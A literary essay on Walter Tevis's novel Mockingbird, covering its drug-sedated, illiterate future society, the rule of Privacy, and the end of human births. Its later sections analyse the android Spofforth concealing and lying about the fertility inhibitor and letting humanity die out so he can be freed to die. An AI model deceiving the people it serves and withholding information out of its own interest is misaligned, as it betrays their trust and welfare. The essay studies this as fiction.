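# Drugs, privacy and the end of births in Walter Tevis's Mockingbird

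## What happens in Mockingbird, and who runs its world?

*Mockingbird* is a science-fiction novel by the American writer Walter Tevis (1928–1984). Most of it takes place in a decaying New York about five centuries after Tevis wrote it. Robots look after a small population of humans, who take tranquillisers daily, live alone and cannot read. Hardly anyone has noticed that births have stopped.

Tevis is better known for *The Hustler* and *The Man Who Fell to Earth*, both made into films, and for *The Queen's Gambit*, made into a television series. For much of his life he earned his living by teaching, first in small-town Kentucky high schools and then, for thirteen years, as a professor of English in Athens, Ohio. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Homage to Fast Eddie's Father*, he went seventeen years without a new book before *Mockingbird*, a gap he put down to drinking. In a 1981 conversation,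 Tevis said the novel's bleak picture of literacy came from twenty-five years of teaching English (Wolinsky, Davidson and Lupoff, 2020, *An Interview with Walter Tevis*). Doubleday published the book in 1980, according to WorldCat's library record, *Mockingbird*, although Kirkus Reviews (1979) listed it for January 1979. It was nominated for the Nebula Award for best novel (Hachette Book Group, *Walter Tevis*).

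The story follows three characters. Robert Spofforth is an android with a metal brain and a body grown from living tissue. He is a dean at New York University, and he wants to die, but his makers built him so that he cannot kill himself. Paul Bentley is a man from Ohio who has taught himself to read. Mary Lou Borne ran away from the institution that was meant to raise her, and she has a far quicker mind than Paul. Tevis tells Spofforth's part in the third person and Paul's and Mary Lou's through first-person journals, as Deighton (2016) describes in *Mockingbird by Walter Tevis*. Readers therefore learn much about this society from two people who are only just discovering it themselves.

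That is one reason the date is hard to determine. Deighton puts the story in the 25th century and the Los Angeles Times in the 24th. SF Encyclopedia's *Tevis, Walter* has "500 years hence", which means the 25th century counting from 1980 or the 26th counting from today. The 25th century is the most likely reading, but the novel's opening pages give no year, and Paul could not supply one. In the early journal entries excerpted in *Reading Is Taboo in Walter Tevis' Harrowing Mockingbird*, he remarks that nineteen is the highest number he can remember using. He keeps seeing "1918" in old films and wonders whether there was once a war that lasted 1,918 days.

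### The story

The first chapter, which BingeBooks reprints, begins at midnight in June. Spofforth walks up Fifth Avenue, barefoot and whistling, to the Empire State Building. The lift is out of order, so he switches off the pain in his legs and lungs and climbs the stairs. Two feet from the edge of the platform his legs stop moving, though he has not decided to stop. He tries to lean forward but cannot. He screams over the city, then stands there until sunrise, when his anger fades and he walks back down to go to work. He makes this attempt every year. On the way out he tells the building's talking door not to have the lift mended, because he prefers to climb.

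The chapter then goes back to explain what he is. Engineers had found a way to record every neural pathway of an adult brain and transfer the recording to a robot. They used it for only one series, the Make Nines, a hundred robots who all carried altered copies of the mind of a gifted, melancholy engineer named Paisley. They first erased from the recording Paisley's memory of his life and as much of his personality as they could without harming the functions they thought useful. Some things survived, including the ability to play the piano and "fragments of old dreams, yearnings, anxieties", which nobody could remove without damaging the rest.

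Spofforth's body grew for four years in a steel tank in a former car factory in Cleveland. He looks like a tall, handsome black man, will never age past thirty, and can grow new teeth and fingers. He has no reproductive organs ("To avoid distractions," one engineer explains), and his jet-black earlobes mark him as a robot. Deighton reports that other Make Nines had killed themselves. Spofforth, the last of the series, is the only one whose programming keeps him alive against his will. In his first year he did chores at a boarding school for human children, where he fell in love with a girl in a red coat and began to feel the sadness that has stayed with him ever since.

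Long afterwards, Paul gets in touch from Ohio to say that he can read and to ask for a job teaching others. Summaries differ on what follows. According to Kirkus Reviews, which also gets Paul's surname wrong, Spofforth hires him as a reading teacher, and Paul learns to read from silent films. According to Deighton, Spofforth turns the request down. In his journal, Paul mentions the slim primers he studied in Ohio, about Roberto, Consuela and their dog Biff. The films come later, when Spofforth puts him to work in the university, watching silent movies and reading the captions aloud into a recorder.

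The job changes Paul. He starts a journal and notices that keeping it makes him pay attention during the day. He finds a thick dictionary in a dusty glass case behind one of hundreds of doors along his corridor, and studies it at night. He sees two young men and a woman set fire to themselves on Fifth Avenue, smiling, while a few passers-by stop to watch. A caption about a baby with croup makes him realise that he has not seen a baby for longer than he can reckon. He also has to work out what a family is from films that show groups of people who live together and weep when one of them dies.

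On his visits to the Bronx Zoo, Paul keeps seeing the same five children, always in white shirts and holding ice-cream cones, who shout happily at the elephant. He also keeps seeing a woman in a red dress in the reptile house. He asks her whether the python is a robot. "I think they are all robots," she answers, which disturbs him so much that he leaves. She is right about the animals, and the children are robots too. The woman is Mary Lou, who lives at the zoo and eats sandwiches from a faulty robot. Paul offers to teach her to read. She moves in with him, they both give up the pills, and she soon reads better than he does.

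Spofforth ends this by having Paul sent to a distant prison, where the inmates work in a shoe factory. Besides being a dean, Spofforth is a Detector, a robot that finds and arrests people who break the rules. Kirkus Reviews gives Paul's offences as "Cohabitation, Reading, and the Teaching of Reading". Mary Lou, by now pregnant, has to live with Spofforth in what Science Fiction Ruminations (2022) calls a "sad charade of married life", which has to be chaste because of how his makers built him. During this time he tells her that he cannot die while any humans are left.

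After Paul escapes, he has few supplies and little idea of where he is, so he follows the beach, according to SFcrowsnest's *Mockingbird by Walter Tevis (SF Masterworks) (book review)*. Along the way he stays with a religious sect and befriends Annabel Baleen, whose community ignores the work she does to provide for it. The novel takes its title from a line he has picked up, "Only the mockingbird sings at the edge of the woods". He reaches New York and finds Mary Lou with their baby daughter. The book ends where it began, on top of the Empire State Building, and this time Spofforth gets his death. Tevis told Wolinsky and colleagues that he had borrowed this structure from *The Scarlet Letter*, which begins and ends with its heroine on a scaffold in the middle of town.

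### Robots that work and robots that don't

Robots in the novel come in numbered makes, and the higher makes can do more. At the school where Spofforth trained, Make Fours did the manual work and a Make Seven ran the place. According to Kirkus Reviews, only the Eights and Nines are clever, and most of the rest are moronic. The door of the Empire State Building is one of the simpler machines, with eyes and a voice. It tells Spofforth that the building is closed for repairs, until he gives his name and make.

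Repairs were already a problem in Spofforth's first year, when the school never had enough equipment to deal with minor breakdowns and kept a few old men around to fill in. One of them, a derelict named Arthur who smelled of synthetic gin, swept the cafeteria and grumbled that people had become so stupid it made him want to cry. By the time of the main story, weeds grow through the pavements of Fifth Avenue and no bridges run to Brooklyn. Empty "thought buses" still go up and down the avenues all night, and a building on Fifth Avenue still makes shoes and hands them out.

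No one can reverse the decay. Patheos' *A Magnificent Book* points out that people lack the basic knowledge to repair anything, let alone a complex machine. Science Fiction Ruminations quotes a passage in which Spofforth looks for ways to mend computers that no human knows how to repair and that "no robots had been programmed to understand". According to Classics of Science Fiction, the population has fallen from billions to a few million, and the robots who care for those left do it badly and are dying out themselves.

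Little remains of government except a computer's voice, and policing has almost disappeared too. A Detection car still drives up Third Avenue at dawn in the first chapter, but Mary Lou has worked out that "the Detectors don't detect anymore", and she tells Paul so at the zoo. She is nearly right, but Spofforth is the last one who does, and he catches them both.

Spofforth runs this world, as far as anyone does. The publisher's description on Fantasy Literature says that he "runs the world", but the passages that Science Fiction Ruminations quotes suggest a smaller role. He believes that New York might have stopped functioning without him, since there are no "really effective humans around", and he spends his days keeping old equipment going. His work is closer to a caretaker's than a ruler's, although he can put people in prison.

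### Reading and school

Reading is a crime in the novel, but the ban has little effect because almost nobody can read. The skill was already rare when Spofforth came out of his tank, and one of the few men who still had it picked Spofforth's name at random from an ancient Cleveland telephone directory. Within a year, Spofforth learned quantum mechanics, robotic engineering and the history of North America's state-owned corporations from recordings and robot tutors, but he still could not read.

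Paul has to start again from nothing. He looks up "disease" and "algebra" in his dictionary, but the definitions contain more words he does not know. He also struggles with numbers and time, and thinks of past years as yellows, blues and reds. Writing things down, or even speaking them into a machine, is as unusual as reading. Paul notes that the Designers, his word for whoever planned this society, made it almost impossible for an ordinary citizen to use a recorder. According to Classics of Science Fiction, Spofforth does not want reading to return. He needs one person to read for the films, but stops that person as soon as someone else can read too.

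The society raised its children in dormitories, away from parents. Spofforth worked at a school, where he swept and emptied ashtrays full of that morning's marijuana butts. The school taught the young "Inwardness, Privacy, Self-fulfillment, Pleasure", and its lessons included a televised lecture on yoga. Privacy is the highest social rule in the novel, and it makes ordinary company an offence.

Paul has kept mostly slogans from his schooling. The earliest is "When in doubt, forget it". When he first wonders where the babies have gone, he thinks "Don't ask—relax" and takes some sopors, the tranquillising pills that most people rely on. Because he was taught that "Alone is best", the families in the films look reckless to him. Another slogan, "quick sex is best", applies to whatever contact remains. He also learned a term at school, the Mistake of Proximity, for spending days at a time with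 other people.

The training also covered how to behave towards robots. In the first chapter an old woman brushes against Spofforth's elbow in the street, sees his markings, looks away at once and apologises twice. She probably knows of Make Nines only from her early lessons. He tells her gently that it is all right, and she takes a sopor and shuffles off.

Mary Lou missed most of this. She escaped her dormitory and lived with an older man who remembered parts of the earlier world and taught her that robots exist to obey people. According to Science Fiction Ruminations, the system should have killed her at birth or once it discovered how intelligent she was. Instead, she grew up with a working knowledge of the machines that everyone else has learned to defer to. When a robot bothers her, she tells it, "Bug off, robot", and it stops. Paul, who completed the full course of schooling, is shocked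 when he first sees her stand up to one.

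## How do the pills and the rule of privacy keep people apart?

Most people in the novel need very little guarding because they take sopors every day and obey Privacy, the rule that forbids questions, eye contact, lasting company and help. Either would probably keep them quiet for a while, but the two together are much harder to escape. People learn from Privacy's slogans to stop wondering and keep away from one another, and anyone who can't manage that can take a pill.

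### When people take sopors

*Sopor* is Latin for a deep sleep. Paul decides for himself when to take sopors and how many to take. He also has to remember to eat first, because he has gone two nights without food.

In his early journal entries, Paul takes the pills mostly to quiet his curiosity, not to relieve pain. On the night he wonders about the missing babies, he takes them only after his slogan has failed ("But I can't relax"). On other nights he studies his dictionary hoping to get sleepy, but the words he can't understand excite him, and he ends up "forced to take a sopor after all".

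The old woman who brushes against Spofforth in the first chapter takes her pill for a different reason from Paul's. She is embarrassed, and a stranger has just spoken kindly to her. Her apology might have led to a conversation, as Paul's question might have led to an answer, but both of them take a pill before that can happen.

Paul has also used the Bronx Zoo to calm himself. The older visitors there watch the robot children dreamily and then smile at one another, "as if reassured". The zoo stops calming him once he suspects that the children are robots, and he writes, "I don't know how to relax."

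### What each slogan prevents

The schools in Tevis's society taught four things, from Inwardness to Pleasure, which the law professor Jorge Contreras (2022) calls the society's fundamental precepts in *Science Fiction and the Law*. A person can follow all four alone. The slogans apply these precepts to particular moments, and each stops a different act.

The slogan "When in doubt, forget it" stops people from following up what they notice. Somebody who sees the same five children at the zoo every week has noticed something that could lead to a discovery, but has been taught to drop it. Paul finds noticing and thinking "sometimes a strain and a bafflement", and he wonders whether the Designers knew that when they had everyone taught to forget, so he doesn't see the advice as purely sinister.

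Paul tells himself "Don't ask; relax" and so keeps himself from asking the next question. Under the rule of Privacy, people are not supposed to question each other either. According to Contreras, looking someone in the eye or asking a personal question can count as a punishable "privacy invasion". When Paul asks Mary Lou about the python, he expects her to retreat into her Privacy, as everyone learns to do when a stranger troubles them. She is silent for so long that he starts to get up before she answers.

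This severely limits what anyone can know. Once Paul has noticed that there are no babies, he wonders whether anybody else has asked about it, but he has no way to find out. Everyone in New York could have the same worry and still believe that nobody else did.

The rule "Alone is best" is meant to stop people from staying together. Paul has already broken it by spending days at a time with other people and, once, by seeing the same students every day for weeks. He feels able to admit this in his journal. Cohabitation goes further and is a crime. It hurts nobody, but it gives two people time to compare what they have noticed.

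"Quick sex is best" supports Privacy by letting people relieve desire, much as a sopor relieves worry, without growing close. If sex were banned, people would still want one another and would have a constant reason to seek company. Fantasy Literature's review says that people learn from birth not to get involved with others "except to quickly satisfy sexual urges". Brief sex satisfies the desire but ends before talk, habit or affection can begin, so both people go home as solitary as they were before.

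### How the pills and the creed support each other

Put together, the pills and the slogans form a loop:

1. People live alone, as their schooling told them to, and have nobody to confide in.
2. Something distresses them, whether it is loneliness, a sad film or a question they can't answer.
3. They repeat a slogan, and if that fails they take a sopor. The distress goes away.
4. They now have no pressing reason to ask what caused it, and Privacy keeps anyone else from asking.
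5. They go on living alone, and the distress comes back.

Paul's journal supports the later steps better than the first. In his early entries he doesn't complain of being lonely. He says only that he can't relax, and what keeps him awake is usually a puzzle. He may be lonely without knowing it, because someone who has hardly ever had company would struggle to say what was missing. Later, the films give him something to compare his life with. Until then, the best evidence that this way of living makes people miserable is that some of them burn themselves to death in public.

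### A burning on Fifth Avenue

Paul sees two young men and a woman burn themselves to death in front of the shoe factory. They are sitting down and look wet, and he guesses they have poured something flammable over themselves. The woman holds a cigarette lighter to the hem of her denim skirt. The flames redden and then blacken them, but none of them seems to be in pain. Paul supposes they are full of "all the right drugs". Several passers-by stop and watch. A bad smell spreads, and Paul leaves.

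Accounts differ on whether bystanders stare. Fantasy Literature says that when people burn themselves, others "try not to stare", because getting involved would be an "invasion of privacy". In Paul's entry about three people burning themselves, bystanders do stare, and Paul doesn't mention Privacy. The review may be describing the custom in general, since Paul has heard that burnings are frequent in New York. In both accounts, nobody tries to put the fire out or asks the people why they are doing it. Either would mean intruding on strangers, whose deaths are their own business under the rule of Privacy.

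The drugs make it easier to stand by. Even people with this training would find a scream hard to ignore, but the drugs keep the three people who are burning from feeling pain. They smile and don't appear to need anything, so the crowd can treat the sight as a curiosity.

Paul has heard that people always do this in threes, which is strange in a society that teaches "Alone is best". These three must have met, talked and agreed on a plan before sitting down side by side to carry it out, and nobody watching them cooperates that much. According to Fantasy Literature, people who become conscious enough to realise they are unhappy tend to kill themselves. If that is right, the three have escaped the fourth step of the loop. They have seen what was wrong with their lives, and could think of no remedy except dying together.

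### How Paul gets out

Paul finds another remedy, mostly because of his job. The silent films upset him long before he understands them. In one, an old man is dying at home rather than in the "hospital dying center" Paul would expect. More relatives than he can count stand around the bed. When the man dies, two girls throw themselves across his body and sob, and even the dog seems to grieve. Paul can't finish the film. He calls it a "spectacle of unnecessary pain" and goes to the zoo to recover. Earlier, when he watched three real people burn on Fifth Avenue, he left because of the smell.

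Like an anthropologist, he works out how the people in the films are attached to one another by watching them. It surprises him that the man and woman in a family are the parents of all its children. He notices that the living keep pictures of the dead on their walls, and he concludes that people must talk a great deal because their lips move all the time. He insists that he isn't judging them and that their breach of "Alone is best" doesn't trouble him, but the risk they take shocks and saddens him. "They seem to feel so much for one another," he writes, and the film about the old man then shows him the harm such feeling can do.

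The grief of those two girls is the best case for Privacy in the early chapters, because people who never grow close to anyone avoid such grief. Paul's schooling was therefore partly true, and he has to decide that closeness is worth the risk.

When Mary Lou first speaks to Bentley, he notices that she is thinking and isn't drugged. He is so unused to this that her eyes remind him of someone under hypnosis. Her remark that all the animals are robots disturbs him because he has been thinking the same thing for days. She has confirmed one of his private doubts, but he walks off without thanking her.

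Paul and Mary Lou's life together breaks each of the slogans. They ask each other questions, stay together, and Paul writes down what he might otherwise forget. Their attachment lasts beyond quick sex, and Mary Lou becomes pregnant. Paul had to learn the word "love" from films whose actors died centuries earlier, and he writes that after watching them he knows he loves her.

Giving up sopors would probably not have been enough by itself. Paul would have seen his situation more clearly without pills, but according to the review, the people who burn themselves also see theirs clearly, and they had one another's company, at least at the end. They presumably lacked any picture of a different way to live, and Paul has spent months watching one. By the time Spofforth has him arrested, Paul has changed too much for the arrest to undo it. In prison and on the long journey home, he learns to live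 without the pills and automated care he was used to.

### Drink and other substitutes for living

Tevis had a personal reason to write about sedation. In the conversation with Wolinsky and colleagues, later printed in the magazine *Brick*, he said that *The Man Who Fell to Earth* was about his becoming an alcoholic and that *Mockingbird* was "about coming out of alcoholism". He added that this was what the book meant to him, and he didn't demand that readers take it the same way.

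Tevis had been sober for nearly five years when the novel came out, according to Shirley Williams, who interviewed him for the Louisville *Courier-Journal* in 1980. He told her that he could never combine drinking with writing, and that after one drink the typewriter was "completely out of the question". Paul has the same trouble with his pills. On the night of his worst question he stops writing to take them, and once he gives them up he reads and writes more than ever.

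The parallel is limited because a drinker in Tevis's America could at least compare himself with sober people, and Tevis had a psychotherapist, whom he praised to Williams. In the novel nearly everyone takes sopors, so nobody's habit stands out, and Privacy would prevent anyone from mentioning it. Paul has no sober person to compare himself with until he meets Mary Lou, which may be why her clear head seems mystical to him.

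Tevis had more than drugs in mind. He told Wolinsky and colleagues that the book sometimes weakens into an attack on television and the modern world, and that he wasn't wholly convinced by everything he had said against them. He said there was "other garbage around before television". But he stood by his belief that "it is very bad for people to find substitutes for living their lives".

That remark applies to the slogans and the zoo as well as the pills. Quick sex replaces attachment, and robot children who shout at an elephant replace real ones. None of these substitutes is painful and most are pleasant, but they do harm because each is good enough to keep people from looking for the real thing.

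In *A Conversation with Walter Tevis*, an interview published in the journal *Extrapolation* in 1985, Tevis described television, mind-altering chemicals and the loss of reading as parts of one drift into passivity. He saw Paul's story as a movement towards activity. This fits the plot well, since Paul takes what he is given at the start, but by the end he has escaped from a prison and made his own way back to New York.

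### Sopors, soma and earlier drug stories

Tevis was working in an established tradition. In *Drug Themes in Science Fiction*, the American novelist Robert Silverberg (1974) surveyed stories about mind-altering drugs for the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. He found two opposing attitudes among their writers. The older, cautionary one treated drugs as a "contemptible anodyne" that weakens people, leaves society listless and may eventually help a totalitarian government to power. The other, which spread after about 1965, treated them as a "gateway to higher reality" that could elevate humanity.

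Silverberg's cautionary examples include L. P. Hartley's *Facial Justice* (1960) and James Gunn's *The Joy Makers* (1961), in which a repressive government stays in power by making euphoric drugs compulsory. He thought the imaginary drugs in such stories were modelled on alcohol and heroin, which blur the mind. *Mockingbird* returned to this older view in 1980, after many writers had spent fifteen years moving away from it. Tevis's history with drink is a likely reason.

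The best-known drug of this kind is soma, from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), and Silverberg discusses it at length. Huxley's world state breeds children in bottles, conditions them for particular jobs and keeps them content with amusements. Soma relieves any remaining restlessness. People take half a gramme for a half-holiday and two grammes for an imaginary trip to the East, then return to what Huxley calls "the solid ground of daily labor and distraction".

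Sopors, like Huxley's soma, take away discontent before it can turn into thought, and people take both drugs willingly. Soma gives its users a holiday and then returns them to work that the state needs them to do, which keeps their society running. Sopors offer calm or sleep, and they keep people comfortable while their society declines. Paul's neighbours have little to return to, because robots do nearly all the work and nobody has a plan for the humans.

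Silverberg separates drugs that let one party direct another, which he associates with totalitarian rule, from "panaceas", which calm the mind without necessarily giving pleasure. Sopors are closer to panaceas, but they still have a large political effect because a calm and solitary population gives Spofforth very little to police.

In a 2009 article in *Utopian Studies*, John Hickman of Berry College counts *Mockingbird* among seven twentieth-century "drug dystopias", his term for fiction in which an invented drug keeps a bad society in place. The label suits the novel, but sopors are only half of what keeps its society in place. People who took them could still sit together, talk and perhaps notice that they were all taking the same pills if the rule of Privacy didn't prevent it.

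Contreras emphasizes the rule of privacy and argues that Tevis reverses a familiar pattern. In *Brave New World*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and Ayn Rand's *Anthem*, society goes wrong when it sacrifices the individual to the group. In *Mockingbird*, "a twisted form of enforced introversion has become orthodoxy", and Contreras traces the downfall to that. Some of his details are unreliable. He calls Paul "Bernard", the name of a character in *Brave New World*, and sets the story in the 23rd century. But the slogans support his main point, since they mostly forbid things people do together.

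The reversal is less complete than he suggests. The creed praises the individual, but the state taught it to children in dormitories, in identical phrases, and almost everyone who learned it now takes the same drug. Those methods are close to Huxley's. "Introversion" isn't quite the right word either, because an introvert wants solitude partly to think. Paul's teachers told him to look inward but to forget whatever he began to wonder about. Paul starts to have a real inner life only when he breaks the rules by using a dictionary, keeping a journal and spending time with another person.

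## Why are no children being born?

Paul is the first person in the novel to ask where the children have gone, and he only gradually sees how large the question is. At the zoo he suspects that five children are robots, and in the *Excerpt* from Tevis's early chapters he also asks, "where are the real children?" Some days later he sees the film about the baby with croup. Later still, he notices that young adults are missing too.

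In *El pajaro burlón*, the novel's Spanish translation (Tevis, 1982), Paul is riding a bus home from the zoo when he realises that nobody in the streets is young. Everyone is at least his age, and he is older than many of the parents in his films. The next day he remembers the dormitory near Toledo, Ohio, where he grew up. His class was the youngest, and no younger class ever followed it. When the children moved on to the next stage of their training, robots and large machines knocked down a building they had used, and later another. He concludes that his must have been the "last generation of children, ever", in the English text that Science Fiction Ruminations quotes.

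The demolition is the most telling part of this memory. Nobody would knock down a school after its pupils left if another class were due, so whoever scheduled the work probably knew that none was coming. Paul had seen evidence that births were ending, but it looked like ordinary building work.

### Are the children at the zoo robots?

The children at the zoo are almost certainly robots, although the evidence is stronger for the python. Mary Lou breaks its case with a rock, pulls the snake out and holds its mouth open, and Paul sees a nuclear battery about a foot down its throat. No one looks inside a child. Paul loses his temper with one of them, a plump, freckled boy who follows him around praising the zebras. He calls the boy a robot and orders him to go away, and at the second order the boy skips off down another path. Paul still isn't sure, because robots are supposed to have coloured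 earlobes but he has heard that some don't. Mary Lou, who lived at the zoo, has no doubt, and she later writes that the robot children's act is obscene.

### What Spofforth knows by August

Tevis then tells the reader something Paul and Mary Lou don't know. One August afternoon Spofforth visits a shabby government building on Central Park West, where he wakes the mayor of New York, asleep behind the front desk. The population records are on the fifth floor, in a talking metal box about the size of a man's head. According to the box, the world has 19,430,769 people, with 2,173,012 in North America and none in Australia.

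Spofforth has come to ask about Mary Lou. She is about thirty, and her record lists her as a candidate for "Extinction" at birth, with no reason given for her survival. He asks when she was sterilised and when she graduated from the dormitory. The box has no record of either, or of the supplementary birth control that women get through sopors. Spofforth says he thought as much. When he asks, the box tells him that no other woman in North America has escaped all three. It offers to call Peking about the dormitories in China, but he declines because he doesn't want to think about it.

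Kirkus Reviews calls Mary Lou "accidentally, the last fecund woman on earth". She is there by accident, but Spofforth stopped the search at North America, so this scene doesn't establish that she is the last one on earth. Spofforth already knew in this August scene that sopors prevented births, although he tells Mary Lou something different that winter.

### What he tells Mary Lou

By winter Mary Lou is pregnant and living with Spofforth. While explaining that the world no longer needs many Detectors, he starts to mention the time when children stopped being born. She asks what he means, and he tries to change the subject to thought buses. When she insists, he says he doesn't know why there are no births, but it has something to do with the population-control equipment. She points out that if nobody is born, there will be nobody left on Earth. He asks whether she really cares, and she realizes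 she doesn't know.

Some days later, over breakfast, Spofforth gives Mary Lou a fuller answer, which he says he found on tapes in the library after their earlier talk. For thirty years most drugs have contained a fertility inhibitor. A computer had decided to reduce the population for one year, but something went wrong and the system never returned to normal. Mary Lou could conceive because she takes neither pills nor marijuana, both of which make her ill. The inhibitor is therefore in more than the sopors.

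If he is telling the truth, nobody intended extinction, and a computer's temporary decision became permanent because of a breakdown. A similar breakdown once left the people of St Louis without pockets for years. Mary Lou at first accepts that it was an accident. Then she asks whether he could fix it. He says that perhaps he could, but he isn't programmed for repairs. She gives him a hard look and asks whether robots can lie, and he doesn't answer.

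She has good reason to ask. Earlier in the novel, Spofforth mends clothing machines on his afternoon walks, and he restored the pockets of St Louis by pulling a dead cat out of the machine that made them. In a courtroom he fixes a robot clerk's limp with one tug on its leg. His story about the library tapes is hard to reconcile with the questions he asked in August. He also hasn't mentioned that before he became a dean he was director of Population Control, where he looked after the ageing computers that kept a daily census and adjusted human fertility. It is unclear from the early chapters whether he still held that post when the one-year plan began, but hardly anyone could have been better placed to notice that the plan hadn't ended.

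### Six causes of a shrinking population

The inhibitor explains the lack of births over the last thirty years, but the population had been falling for much longer. Later in the book, Tevis gives six reasons for the decline, which Science Fiction Ruminations quotes from page 145. Most of them concern whether people want children, but one is sterilisation.

| Cause | What it affects | Where it appears in the story |
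|---|---|---|
| Fear of overpopulation | The wish for children, and later the ability | A computer plans a year of fewer births |
| Perfected sterilisation | The ability | Spofforth expects to find a date for it in Mary Lou's record |
| The end of the family | The wish | Children grow up in dormitories, and Cohabitation is a crime |
| Absorption in inner experience | The wish | Schools teach Inwardness, and adults turn to drugs and television |
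| Loss of interest in children | The wish | Visitors to the zoo are content with robot children |
| Flight from responsibility | The wish | People leave nearly all work and care to robots |

Births would not have ended just because people stopped wanting children. The girl in the red coat, whom Spofforth loved in his first year, grew up in a dormitory that taught quick sex. She slept with about 120 men and led what Tevis presents as an aimless life, but she still had a few children. People who have plenty of sex will still have some babies, wanted or not, unless something prevents it. Sterilisation and the inhibitor reduce births to zero.

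The loss of the wish for children explains why nobody corrected the fault. If couples had still hoped for children, a year without pregnancies would have caused alarm, and a second year would have sent many of them to doctors. Because few people still wanted children, nobody was waiting for the plan to end, and a one-year measure could run for thirty years.

### The fear of overpopulation around 1970

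The first cause on the list, fear of overpopulation, was familiar to Tevis's readers. *Overpopulation in Late Twentieth-Century American Imagination* (Harrington, 2020) recounts how the English writer Thomas Malthus popularised this fear in 1798 by arguing that population grows faster than the food supply. It returned strongly in the United States in the 1960s, along with the environmental movement and demands for birth control. In a 1971 Gallup poll, 46 per cent of respondents called American population growth a major problem. Popular science writers and science-fiction authors played on fears of a ruined environment, a lower standard of living and less personal freedom.

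Harrington's examples include the film *Z.P.G.* (1972), which opens with an announcement from a world council that has spent four months looking for a remedy. The council has rejected selective euthanasia and mass sterilisation, and instead decrees that "childbearing is herewith forbidden", on pain of death. The title stands for "zero population growth", which strictly means that births and deaths balance. Kirkus Reviews counted zero population growth among the present-day vices that *Mockingbird* attacks, but in Tevis's future there are no births at all.

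It has also adopted both measures that the film's council rejected. Sterilisation is routine, and the system selects some newborns for death. Mary Lou's record mentions high "genetic indeterminacy" immediately before it lists her as a candidate. The wording recalls an episode earlier in Harrington's history, when American officials forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people they considered inferior. No edict or punishment is needed to make people take the inhibitor, because they already swallow it every evening for other reasons.

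Harrington finds that Americans of the period were uneasy about both controlling reproduction, which seemed too extreme, and doing nothing, which seemed bound to fail. Most overpopulation stories dwelt on the crowding that might follow if people did nothing, but Tevis wrote about a remedy that kept working after the problem had gone. The number of humans was already dwindling when Spofforth ran the company that made thought buses, before he moved to Population Control, so the computer was probably cutting births when there were already too few.

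### How a population can end without a bad year

Without births, the latest possible date of extinction depends on the age of the youngest person, not the size of the population. Tevis gives a population of 19,430,769, the youngest of them about thirty. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone dies at a hundred and that the population is spread evenly between thirty and a hundred.

- The last person dies in seventy years. A billion people of the same ages would be gone in the same year.
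- About 278,000 people die each year, or one in seventy at the start. In a steady population with the same lifespan, one in a hundred would die each year.
- After ten years 16.7 million people are left. Half the original number remain after thirty-five years.

Suicides and accidents would bring the end closer, and only a birth could delay it. But the decline is hard to notice in any one year. Funerals are somewhat more common than in a healthy society, and the streets are slightly emptier, in a city that has been emptying for generations. The population also loses its chance to recover long before the last person dies. If the youngest women are thirty, nearly all of them will be past childbearing within twenty years, fifty years before the last death.

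If people lived in families, they would notice that births had stopped. A woman with three sisters, for example, would wonder why she had no nieces or nephews. In the dormitories, children mixed only with others their own age, so being the youngest felt normal. As adults, they have no parents asking about grandchildren and no children growing up next door. The robot children at the zoo make the absence of real ones even harder to notice.

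Numbers would help too, but the schools taught Paul to count only to ten. According to the records box, one of his "yellows" is half a year, but he doesn't know how many yellows he has lived. An exact count of the human race is available in a building a few miles from where he works. The mayor in charge of the building has to ask a computer which floor the records are on, and he tells Spofforth that nobody comes in off the street to talk to the records.

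Without books or old films, people also have no earlier time to compare with their own. Even Mary Lou hadn't noticed the missing children until Paul mentioned them. When he visits her at the zoo one night, she tells him that since she began memorising her life she has sensed that one thing comes after another, and that things change. Tevis treats this as a discovery, and people who haven't made it see nothing odd in a world of middle-aged people.

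### Spofforth's reason for letting it happen

Spofforth has noticed that births have stopped, and he has a reason to want this to continue. He cannot die while there are humans to serve, so the death of the last human would free him. The Science Fiction Ruminations review leaves out this connection between his unhappiness and the falling population, but a reader commenting there calls it "a strong reveal when it comes". It makes his breakfast story look like half the truth at best. At the very least, he knew what was in the drugs, thought he might be able to stop it, and kept quiet. If he has a method, it is only to wait, which he can do for seventy years because he is a robot and never ages.

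His behaviour towards Mary Lou doesn't fit this motive neatly. Anyone who wanted humanity to end should have been appalled by her pregnancy, but he brings her food and books and tells her to rest her back. He spends two hours searching the stock of five stores for a red coat with a black velvet collar, like the one worn by the girl he loved. Mary Lou wears it when he takes her for a walk in the snow, holding her hand. He seems to want to live as a human as well as to die, and waiting for humanity to die out can't give him both.

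On the assumptions above, the birth of Mary Lou's daughter, Jane, moves the latest date of extinction from seventy years away to a hundred. If Jane has children, humanity may not die out.

Tevis mentions another way out in the opening chapter, where he says that only a human being can make Spofforth die. The blurb of the Spanish edition claims that Spofforth looks after Mary Lou and her baby so that she will kill him. The blurb also wrongly sets the story in the twenty-first century, so it is weak evidence of his motive, but he does end up needing her help to die. She and Paul go with him to the top of the Empire State Building and help him complete the suicide that his legs had always prevented, and he dies while there are still people to serve.

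### Can births begin again?

Jane's birth proves that at least some people can still have children. Paul had taken sopors since childhood, yet he fathered Jane within weeks of moving in with Mary Lou, not long after he gave them up. So either the fertility inhibitor in sopors works only on women or its effect on men wears off quickly. Any woman who hasn't been sterilised might become fertile again if she stopped taking the drugs, without anyone repairing a computer. Spofforth's search found no woman in North America who had escaped all three of sterilisation, birth control and graduation. There could still be women who take the drugs but were never sterilised, though Tevis doesn't say how many. There may also be others like Mary Lou in China, where Spofforth chose not to look.

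If there are none, the survival of the species depends on one family. Kirkus Reviews describes the couple as "starting an Eden all over again", and Tevis encourages the comparison by having Mary Lou pick a plastic fruit from the python's cage and hand it to Paul. Any children they have after Jane will be her siblings, and when she is twenty, the youngest men outside her family will be about fifty. Men of that age can still father children, but the species would have very few ways to continue. Mary Lou's more immediate worry before the birth is that her child will have nobody to play with.

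## Has anyone conquered humanity, and is the novel's account convincing?

The opening chapter of *Mockingbird*, which tells how robots came to hold their jobs, contains no war or coup, and most of the robots are too stupid to want anything. The outcome still looks like a conquest, because robots run nearly everything, the humans are dying out, and the cleverest robot left has a reason to want them gone.

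### A tyranny with nobody in charge

In the 1981 conversation with Wolinsky and colleagues, Richard Lupoff suggested to Tevis that the novel portrayed a peculiar tyranny that coaxes people into accepting their own domination, without a fist or whip. Tevis agreed and added, "And nobody much is doing it." People in the novel's world could do nearly anything they liked, he said, "but nobody knows that".

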